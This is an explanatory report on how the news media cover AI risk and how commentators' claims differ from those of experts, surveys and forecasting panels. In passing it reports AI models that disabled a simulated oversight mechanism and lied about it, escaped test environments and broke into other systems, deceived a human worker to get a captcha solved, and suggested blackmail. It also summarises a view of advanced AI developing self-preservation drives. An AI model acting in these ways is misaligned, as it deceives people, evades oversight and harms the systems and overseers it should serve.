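# Media coverage of AI risk and the gap between public commentators and technical experts

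## Who speaks about AI risk, and what the claims are

Media coverage of AI risk consists of news reporting, commentary and broadcast discussion about the dangers of artificial intelligence. Hardly anyone outside the field reads its research papers, so most people hear the claims second or third hand, from a journalist or podcast host who got them from a researcher or company employee. The claims change as people pass them along. Critics disagree about whether the press exaggerates or overlooks what AI can do, and both sides can be right about different stories.

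### How the subject reached general news

The fear that artificial beings might turn on humanity is older than the computer; the science writer Philip Ball, in Prospect, traces it to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818). The modern argument reached general readers in 2014 with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, whose title is the usual word for AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. It became front-page news in the spring of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. In March the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in the training of AI systems. On 1 May newspapers reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, had left Google to speak freely about the dangers. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement,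 in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), that ranked the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signatories, while the Los Angeles Times (2023) was already asking in a headline whether it was all a marketing ploy. That September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning to the European Parliament. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in which their models broke out of test environments or got into real computer systems without permission, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. In September of that year, Jacob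 Coxon's resignation from Anthropic made extinction a world news story within days.

### Four kinds of claim

Hinton made several claims about AI risk in May 2023. Fortune (2023) reported his worry that "bad actors" would use AI for bad things. In the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, he said that chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people but soon might be. By the end of the month he had signed the extinction statement. "AI pioneer warns of dangers" is an accurate headline for all of these claims, but a reader would need different evidence to check each one.

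Present harms are the damage AI already does, such as fraud, bias, misinformation and lost work. The evidence comes from ordinary sources such as court records, complaints, employment statistics and audits of a system's errors. It can still be thin, so a writer can be right that a present harm exists but badly wrong about its size. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that grew out of an intergovernmental summit, finds that AI-assisted scams, blackmail and fake intimate images are well documented, but that nobody has good systematic data on how common they are. On jobs, it cites research from the United States and Denmark that found no link between an occupation's exposure to AI and its overall employment, as well as several studies that found falling employment among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations.

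In deliberate misuse, a person uses AI to help cause harm. This category overlaps with present harms, since fraud belongs to both, but it deserves a separate name because people also fear larger attacks, such as one on a power grid or one using a biological weapon. The evidence comes from records of real attacks and tests of how much help a model gives. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. They also report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. This is a weaker finding than showing that the models can provide such help, and headline writers may miss the difference. Even with a very knowledgeable model, an attacker needs materials and a laboratory, and it is hard to measure how far those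 obstacles still hold people back.

Loss of control is a claim about the system's own behaviour. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people could regain control only at extreme cost, or never. They set out three conditions: the system must have the capabilities to undermine control, it must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must deploy it where it has the access to do harm. Each condition needs its own evidence, and most of the existing evidence comes from laboratories. In one experiment, researchers told a model to reach a goal "at all costs", and it disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. This is decent evidence of capability but weaker evidence of propensity, since the instruction partly prompted the behaviour.

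Events outside the laboratory count for more, but they also need careful reading. Infostart's Hungarian news report *Egy lemondás, amely megrázhatja az MI-piacot* (2026) describes an OpenAI test in which a model got from an isolated environment onto the internet and broke into another company's systems, without causing damage. The incident bears directly on whether AI systems do things their developers did not expect, but much less on whether people could stop them. Bengio and colleagues had concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, but they drew on research published before December 2025, and they noted that the length of task an AI agent could complete alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

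Extinction is an outcome, and the route to it that people argue about most runs through loss of control of a superintelligence. Many versions of the argument add recursive self-improvement: AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which does the next round of research, and so on in a repeating cycle. If the cycle ran fast enough, capabilities could outgrow human supervision within a few years, which is why the people who give near dates so often mention it. (Existential risk is a slightly wider term than extinction. It also takes in a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, even if everybody survives.)

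Past cases cannot settle a claim about human extinction, but researchers can gather evidence on the steps that would have to come first and examine the argument that connects them. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on AI and existential risk, hold that such futures can be neither proved nor disproved, only judged more or less plausible, and they fault much of the literature for leaving its assumptions unexamined. The usual formula for risk multiplies the size of a loss by its probability. When the loss is human extinction, even a small probability yields an enormous risk, so the dispute is then about a probability that nobody can measure. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus (2026) questions the last step of the argument. He grants for the sake of argument that machines are superintelligent and are trying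 to take over, but complains that he has never seen a sophisticated account of how this would kill every last person.

Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warns in Prospect that rules built around "a future fantasy" draw effort away from governing the technology that exists. Apart from the word "fantasy", which implies that the risk is not real, this is a claim about priorities. People easily mistake it for a denial, but someone could accept it while thinking extinction quite possible.

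### Experts, commentators and people who are both

In this report, a technical expert is someone who researches, builds or evaluates AI systems. Academic researchers can usually publish what they like, though they may not see companies' unreleased models. Company staff see those models and often own shares in their employer. Safety researchers study how AI systems might cause harm or escape control, and how to prevent it. They work in universities, companies and nonprofits, and many of them probably chose the field because they already thought the danger was serious. A public commentator is a journalist, columnist, podcast host, author or online creator who interprets AI for a general audience.

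Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable commentators, and that most insiders' predictions have been wrong. Marcus writes that a former employee of two AI companies is well placed to testify to what colleagues there believe, but much less well placed to say how a war between people and machines would go, and that the media too rarely make this distinction. Marcus's position is easier to defend because it can be applied claim by claim, while defending Ball's would require comparing insiders' and outsiders' forecasts on the same questions.

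The definition of a technical expert also leaves out people whose knowledge matters. Scientists of consciousness, such as Anil Seth at the University of Sussex, are the people to ask whether a chatbot could be conscious, and Stilgoe knows more about regulation than most engineers do. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objects in Prospect to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She says interviewers readily believe industry figures and treat critics as sceptics. Fame also distorts the picture of who is warning about AI. In the Associated Press' *'Godfather of AI' leaves Google, warns of tech's dangers* (2023), the people sounding alarms include the industrialist Elon Musk, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, though the reporter separates insiders' concerns from theirs.

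Some people are both experts and commentators. Yoshua Bengio won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. He also signed the extinction statement, and Bareis and colleagues describe him as an influential spokesperson on existential risk. Marcus is a scientist who also writes a newsletter for general readers, so he is both a source for journalists and a competing commentator. Lex Fridman, who hosts a popular interview podcast, trained as an engineer and worked as a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. With people like these, asking what a particular statement is based on is more useful than deciding whether the speaker is an expert or a commentator.

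### Frames and agendas

The idea of framing, from the study of mass media, explains how coverage can mislead without containing a false sentence. A frame is the angle of a story, which makes some causes, harms and remedies prominent and leaves others out. Entman (1993) gives the standard account in *Framing*, describing it as selection and salience, where salience means making information more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A frame can include a definition of a problem, its cause, a moral judgement and a recommended remedy, though a given text need not include all four.

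Entman's best-known illustration comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the safe option was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it, compared with 22% when the same option was described as 400 people dying.

Reporters have similar freedom in covering the OpenAI model that left its test environment. One could describe a company's security failure and present better isolation as the remedy. Another could call it an early case of machines getting out of control and quote someone who wants a pause, and a third could treat the disclosure as advertising for a powerful product. All three might report identical facts. On Entman's account, a contrary quotation near the end would do little to balance any of these stories, because scattered opposing facts do not challenge the frame.

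Agenda-setting is the media's influence on which issues people think are important, as distinct from what they think about those issues. The classic test is McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 US presidential campaign, they interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided how to vote, and asked them what the key issues were. They then sorted the political news in the papers, magazines and broadcasts that served the town into 15 categories. The emphasis in major news items correlated with the voters' judgements at .967, where 1 would be a perfect match. McCombs and Shaw noted that a correlation does not prove that the media influenced voters. Editors might have been following their readers, but this is less likely because five of the nine outlets were national and none of the others originated in Chapel Hill.

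A month of stories about AI causing human extinction could push AI up the list of public worries without persuading anyone that extinction is likely. A survey that measures only how concerned people are would not show whether they think extinction is likely.

### Three gaps

The phrase "the gap between experts and the public" often covers three different disagreements.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans hold this view. To find out whether technical experts differ from the public, a pollster would have to ask them the same question, and the answer could depend on whether the experts were company staff or academics.

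A good way to compare the claims of experts and commentators is to check whether the danger they describe depends on machines becoming conscious. Bengio and colleagues define the capabilities relevant to loss of control purely by what a system does, and state that they assume nothing about consciousness. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, a commentator's attack on the press, sums up weeks of coverage as a false message that software had gained human-level awareness and was poised to kill everybody. Yet IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers in those stories, had said that current models are not an extinction threat. Either the press distorted the warning or Bode misrepresented the coverage, and in both cases the gap is between researchers and the people interpreting them. Commentators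 are not the only source of the confusion, however, since Bareis and colleagues found that a considerable share of the academic papers they reviewed also tie loss of control to mental states such as consciousness or sentience.

Experts disagree about whether it is plausible that loss of control could end in extinction. Bengio and colleagues attribute this to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them.

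Readers can easily mistake a disagreement among experts for one between commentators and experts. In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, a political commentator asks where on earth AI researchers get their percentages for human extinction. The commentator is relying on Marcus and has in effect joined one side of an argument that experts were already having, though the piece reads like a layman contradicting them.

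## What technical experts believe, and where they disagree

Technical experts give very different estimates of how likely AI is to end in catastrophe. Such an estimate is informally called p(doom), and people often state theirs without a date or a definition. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists some of the best-known figures. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, gives 0%. Hinton and the safety researcher Paul Christiano give about 50%, while Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy are close to 100%. The figures come from a list on the website of PauseAI, a campaign group, so they cover only people prominent enough for someone to have recorded their answers. Surveys and forecasting tournaments give a better idea of what less famous experts think.

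### Tools and agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience or publications in machine learning, about a tenth of the 1,090 Field emailed. Two thirds of the respondents were academic researchers, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. Field acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

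The respondents rated nine statements on a five-point scale. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. A danger can be both real and exaggerated, so these results don't conflict, but a journalist who reported only one of them would give readers the wrong idea. 42% thought that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, was too far away to be worth worrying about. (AGI usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but definitions vary a lot. Field's was AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.)

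Field's main finding is that respondents who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that humans can always turn off a misbehaving system and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" view. In the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view, sufficiently advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and researchers should worry about catastrophe. The underlying disagreement is about what kind of thing a future AI will be, and people who differ on that can draw opposite lessons from the same experiment.

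Field measured correlations between answers, which could come from two opposing camps or equally from a smooth spread of opinion, and the average answers were close to the middle of the scale. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites the survey as evidence of "two polarized camps", but the data don't support that conclusion. Safety researchers did answer differently from the other groups. On whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, they averaged 1.29 out of 5, against 2.93 for academics and 2.71 for industry. But every average that Field gives for safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, so the group probably had only seven people.

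Field also asked how well the respondents knew some basic ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence and scalable oversight. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost anything. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, and the figure for scalable oversight was 58%. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. The paper's abstract wrongly says that only 21% "had heard of" it, when at least 37% knew a little about it or more.

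Respondents who knew AI safety concepts tended to be more concerned about AI. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that humans can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence was more weakly linked to rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of .23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The most concerned respondents were, however, slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the safety research, but people who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about its dangers, and the survey cannot separate these explanations. Field also randomly assigned respondents one of four short readings, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary magazine article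 about AI. Opinions barely changed, though five minutes of reading may be too little to change them.

### What a paid panel expects

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) rewards participants for being right, unlike most surveys of AI researchers, including the large AI Impacts surveys of conference authors. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge forecasts, has run the panel since June 2025, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. In the first three surveys, 339 experts took part: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The term "AI experts" is broad here, since fewer than half of them are computer scientists or work in the industry. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, people with a measured record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments,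 and a sample of the public.

About once a month, panellists answer five or six questions, each with a written rule for deciding later what happened. They give a probability for an event, or a range for a quantity, and explain their reasons. Experts receive about $167 per survey, and there are prizes for accuracy. The organisers calculate the prizes with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people do best by stating what they really believe. Guests on news programmes have no such incentive. In the classic version for yes-or-no questions, the penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. A person who believes the probability is 70% but says 100% has an expected penalty of 0.30, compared with 0.21 for saying 70%.

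The sample overrepresents experts with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which concern about AI risk is common. They made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who responded. Employees of the leading AI laboratories are underrepresented, at 18% of those invited and 8% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for both imbalances, and the main results hardly changed.

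About half of the variation in the forecasts came from experts disagreeing with one another and about half from individual experts being unsure, so a median without a range leaves out most of what the panel believes. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%. In September 2026, about a year after the forecasts, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that thousands of AI agents had found, as Live Science reported.

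The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports the panel's AGI timelines. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

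The summary "Experts expect AGI by 2050" omits the assumption that AGI arrives this century. The panel's median probability for that assumption is 80%, and the median chance of AGI by 2050 if it holds is 50%, which gives about a 40% chance overall. This figure is approximate because the two medians may belong to different people. The year by which the panel thinks AGI is more likely than not is therefore somewhat later than 2050.

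### The leaders' shorter timelines

Leaders of AI companies give much earlier dates. The Forecasting Research Institute collected some of their statements when it launched the panel. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Musk, who leads the AI company xAI, thought in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human by the end of 2025. In August 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind more cautiously expected AGI in perhaps five to ten years.

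By October 2026 Hassabis had shortened his estimate to two or three years, according to the Free Press Journal. A month earlier Amodei had warned that a swarm of AIs could be capable of "taking over the entire internet" within a year, according to The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026). Definitions explain some of the gap between the leaders and the panel, since Hassabis means a system with all of people's cognitive capabilities and doesn't specify its price, but they are unlikely to explain a difference of two decades.

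Industry staff in general do not seem to share the leaders' view. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry employees and policy specialists with one another, only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, or 7.8%, where chance alone would produce about 5%. A reporter who quotes a chief executive as the voice of "AI experts" is quoting an outlier, even within the industry. This comparison has a weak spot, however: only 20 of the 76 industry panellists worked for one of the five leading AI companies, and people there may know things that the others don't. (The launch report also compared the leaders' claims with a question about slow, moderate and rapid progress, and the institute revised its account of that question after readers objected, as comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* record.)

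Company leaders are outliers, but recent progress has matched their forecasts better than the panel's. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and company leaders mostly a little faster. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders said would happen in six months took between six and 18. Todd is not neutral, having argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but Todd's own forecasts were also too slow, according to the article.

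LEAP's spring 2026 survey shows how quickly a forecast can become outdated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the longest software tasks a model can complete with 80% success, based on how long the tasks take a human. When the survey opened in April, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

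### The tournament and its accuracy check

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* comes closest to directly testing whether people who make good predictions about AI hold a particular view of extinction. It draws on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats made forecasts for four months. The forecasting ended on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants could earn rewards for accuracy and for written arguments that made others more accurate.

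The median expert put the risk of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to the Longterm Wiki, a reference site. Arguing about the risk changed few minds. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group, all experts in a relevant field, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The participants then looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their views the most.

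By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of them were about how well AI would do on tests, and both groups had thought the eventual results unlikely:

| Test | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
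| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, the experts had given these outcomes a 24.6% chance and the superforecasters 9.7%, so both groups did poorly, though the experts did better. All four questions depended on how fast the same kind of AI model would improve, so the results are closer to one surprise than four. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both groups had overestimated progress in green technology, and individual forecasters in each did no better than a simple formula that extended the current trend.

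The Forecasting Research Institute then found almost no correlation between each person's accuracy and their concern about long-term risks such as extinction. This is perhaps unsurprising, because a forecaster can predict exam scores perfectly without knowing whether a superintelligence would try to escape human control and whether it would succeed. The groups' accuracy scores were also close together, which makes any relationship harder to see.

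Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, tells The Irish Times that predictions about AI catastrophe are guesses coloured by what people want, and that their wide spread shows how little anybody knows. The tournament's results are broadly consistent with that. Véliz also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth on extinction, but their record so far gives no reason to prefer their estimate to the experts'. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

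### Do the people who build AI know best?

When Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, few journalists asked where the number came from. Ball describes the prevailing assumption in Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*: these people make the technology, so surely they know best. The American senator Bernie Sanders told the BBC's *Newsnight* that you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves say such things. Written out in full, the argument runs roughly like this:

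1. People who build AI know more than outsiders about what current systems can do, partly because they see unreleased models.
2. This makes them better at predicting what future systems will be able to do.
3. It also makes them better at judging whether those systems would escape control and kill everybody.
4. They say what they honestly believe.
5. They put the risk of extinction at 10% or more.
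6. So the public should accept a figure of about that size.

Some, but not all, of the people who build AI put the risk at 10% or more. Hinton told *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". LeCun, who has also built AI for decades, puts the risk near zero, so anyone who defers to builders still has to choose which ones to believe.

Ball, who thinks industry work makes people less reliable, accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere but argues that their jobs give them no special insight into extinction. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could wipe out humanity, Coxon pointed to the OpenAI model that had broken out of its test environment. Ball replies that he could have made up that story himself, without inside knowledge. He adds that Hubinger's number seems to have been "plucked out of thin air".

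An expert's judgement is easier to trust when the expert gets prompt feedback on it, has a good record, has no strong motive to slant the answer, and is speaking about the right field. People who build AI get prompt feedback on predictions about what it can do, since a researcher who expects a new model to pass a test soon finds out. No one gets useful feedback on predictions of human extinction, or ever will. Hubinger's number is still meaningful, because a probability can express how strongly someone believes something, and superforecasters regularly produce such numbers. But superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers became known, and nobody has a record of predicting human extinction.

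Ball is less convincing when he says that most of the industry's predictions have been wrong. He is right about the early days, when some of the field's founders expected machines with human-like intelligence within a couple of decades. But on recent progress, the experts in the tournament beat the superforecasters, and in Todd's scoring the company leaders came closest of all. Predictions about AI's effects on the world have done worse. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, grants that the people who predicted rapid improvement were right, then asks where the economic growth and job losses are. Correctly predicting an AI's exam scores is weak evidence that someone is right about unemployment, and even weaker evidence that they are right about extinction.

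The effect of incentives is less clear. Ball suggests that alarm can help sell AI, since a product that might end civilisation must be very powerful. But an employee with shares could lose money if the same alarm led governments to restrict the product, so it is hard to say which way the bias runs. Véliz worries that the people making decisions about AI are gambling with other people's lives more than their own, which could lead them to take risks that the public would refuse. In the one relevant measurement, from LEAP, industry employees who had a financial reason to be accurate made much the same forecasts as everybody else, which counts against the idea that a job in AI ruins people's judgement. However, those forecasts were about progress and adoption, not extinction.

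The argument for deferring to the people who build AI is weakest when the question is whether a system would kill everybody, rather than what it can do, because answering that takes knowledge of computer security, biology, infrastructure and government as well as machine learning. Even understanding the OpenAI incident took more than one kind of expertise. As Ball reports, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that the company had turned off safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Field's results also show that many AI researchers have never studied the arguments about loss of control.

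Journalists have good reason to trust builders on what AI will be able to do in the next year or two, if they allow for some delay. On extinction, a builder's estimate is one informed opinion, and reporters should ask what it is based on. So far, very little evidence supports Ball's claim that insiders are less reliable.

### Capability and its effects

Some academic researchers accept most of what the industry says about progress but reject its picture of the future. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) plot opinion by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. People in one corner of the chart think superintelligence will sweep the bottlenecks away. They include many company leaders and some of the industry's fiercest critics. The leaders and critics disagree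 about whether the outcome will be good but agree on how it will come about. People in the opposite corner treat existing institutions as fixed and want to fit the technology to them.

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. In medicine, their main example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so a prediction that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases depends on whether anyone can make the trials faster. Two of the three researchers made a similar case in 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They gave the example of a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice.

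Kapoor and colleagues call AI transformative and do not claim that it is safe or overhyped, though a headline writer could easily present their view that way. They want society to become more resilient to AI's harms instead of relying only on making models safe. They also take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to test for it. They see AI improving rapidly on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and a growing gap between its performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. In their first trials of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers written by AI agents. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the trials as models improve.

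Their disagreement with people who expect an early catastrophe depends a good deal on the results. Slow adoption by hospitals and employers can delay the effects of a technology that people must choose to use, but it would do much less to hinder an AI system that improved itself inside a company's own data centres and then acted without permission.

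## How newsrooms choose AI stories and sources

Most AI stories start with something a company has just released. In a 2018 study from Oxford's Reuters Institute, nearly 60% of British news articles about AI dealt with industry products, initiatives or announcements (cited in Nielsen, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*). *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) reports that news outlets in Brazil also echo product launches, the specialist technology press most of all.

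### From announcement to headline

A company's account of its own research can already be misleading when it reaches journalists. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it also published a system card, a document describing the model's training, failures and safety tests. The card described how GPT-4 had pretended to have poor eyesight to get a human worker to solve a captcha, one of the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) reports that, according to the transcripts, the testers had instructed GPT-4 to hire somebody and had given it an account, a false name and a credit card. OpenAI left that out, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari repeated the story on two television shows and in The New York Times.

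Companies also choose who hears their news first. Under an embargo, reporters see a paper or product early and agree to hold their stories until a set hour. In an exclusive, one outlet gets the material or the interview alone. An embargo at least gives reporters time to read, but both arrangements give them a reason to stay on good terms with the company. (Critics of the industry manage access too: RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) relays a Pirate Wires report that a public relations firm was booking interviews for Coxon the day after he posted his warning.)

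Once one outlet has a story, others follow. Charlie Warzel, who covers technology for The Atlantic, calls this a "swarming effect" in Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*. Journalists see a subject all over their social media feeds and conclude that everyone is talking about it. After Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, outlets including Business Insider, Fortune and Mashable repeated the number as if it were a fact, according to *Sincerity Wins The War* in Where's Your Ed At, a newsletter hostile to the industry.

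Deadlines make these problems worse. Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, tells Straight Arrow that a story can suffer from being even a day late. Newsrooms also lack expertise. When Google fired the researcher Timnit Gebru over a paper she had written with Bender and others, most outlets reported the dispute, but Karen Hao, then at MIT Technology Review, asked Bender for the paper and explained it to general readers. Bender recalls in Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *How LLMs Are Breaking the News* (2024) that this took Hao less than 24 hours. Hao could do it because she had spent her first years on the beat learning how the research worked.

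A reporter or editor without that knowledge can damage a quotation while trying to make it clearer. In *Correcting the Record*, Bender (2024) gives an example from her own experience.

The BBC interviewed Bender about chatbots and recipes. She meant to counter hype about AI, and she talked about a program that an engineer might design from a database of ingredients. But the published article had her "concede" that more sophisticated AI might help in future, and it added the words "to give the AI" in brackets inside her quotation.

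Headlines distort stories by favoring the most striking detail. *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) criticizes a 2019 CNN story headlined "AI may be as effective as medical specialists at diagnosing disease". An expert had told CNN that the real story was the shoddy standard of testing in the field, but CNN put this near the end. Online creators can try several headlines for the same piece. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, published one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail. When it flopped, he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", a detail from deep in the research paper, and the video reached 10 million views. He shared this as advice with other creators, according to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), a Washington Post report published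 in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

Porto most wants to see follow-up reporting on whether a product worked, whether people adopted it, and whether it solved a problem. By the time anyone could answer these questions, reporters have moved on to the next release. In December 2019 The New York Times ran a long feature on Bakpax, software for grading homework, that relied almost entirely on company spokespeople. Bakpax shut down in May 2022.

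Felix Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies AI and the news, is a little more hopeful than Porto. He describes a hype cycle that begins with wild promises, moves on to utopian or dystopian stories, and leads to more careful coverage after some months. He and Porto can both be right, because reporters may come to understand chatbots better over a year without anyone going back to check a particular company's claims. Simon thinks journalists still tend to accept such claims without serious scrutiny.

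### Who counts as an expert

Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, examined a sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry. The rest included academics, officials and campaigners. The Times described people from companies as "AI experts" and a professor at Berkeley as an "outside expert".

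Bender makes this objection to how the press decides who counts as an expert, and she has experienced the problem herself. In 2022 The New York Times Magazine wrote that "some skeptics" thought language models were capable only of blind mimicry. Kapoor and Narayanan list this as one of their pitfalls, because the magazine labeled Bender and others as skeptics instead of engaging with their argument. Calling someone a skeptic rather than an expert describes their attitude instead of their knowledge, so readers can discount their view without hearing the reasons for it.

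Barakat's percentage needs some care, because a newspaper that reports on companies will naturally quote people who work at them, and the figure doesn't distinguish an executive explaining a lawsuit from one predicting the future of humanity. Insiders' record on recent AI progress also makes them worth hearing on the next models. That includes the people from AI laboratories and government who, according to Columbia Journalism Review, told the columnist Ezra Klein one after another that AGI was close. Reporters most need other sources on how those models will affect society.

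People worried about AI complain that when a programme pairs one alarmed researcher with one who is unconcerned, viewers may think that few researchers are worried or that the field is evenly split. Field's survey partly supports them, since more than three quarters of respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that they are not. Among more than 3,700 responses from researchers, the most frequent concerns were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Field asked people whether they agreed with a statement, while the larger survey counted the worries they mentioned. Someone who wrote "fake news" might still agree about catastrophic risks if asked.

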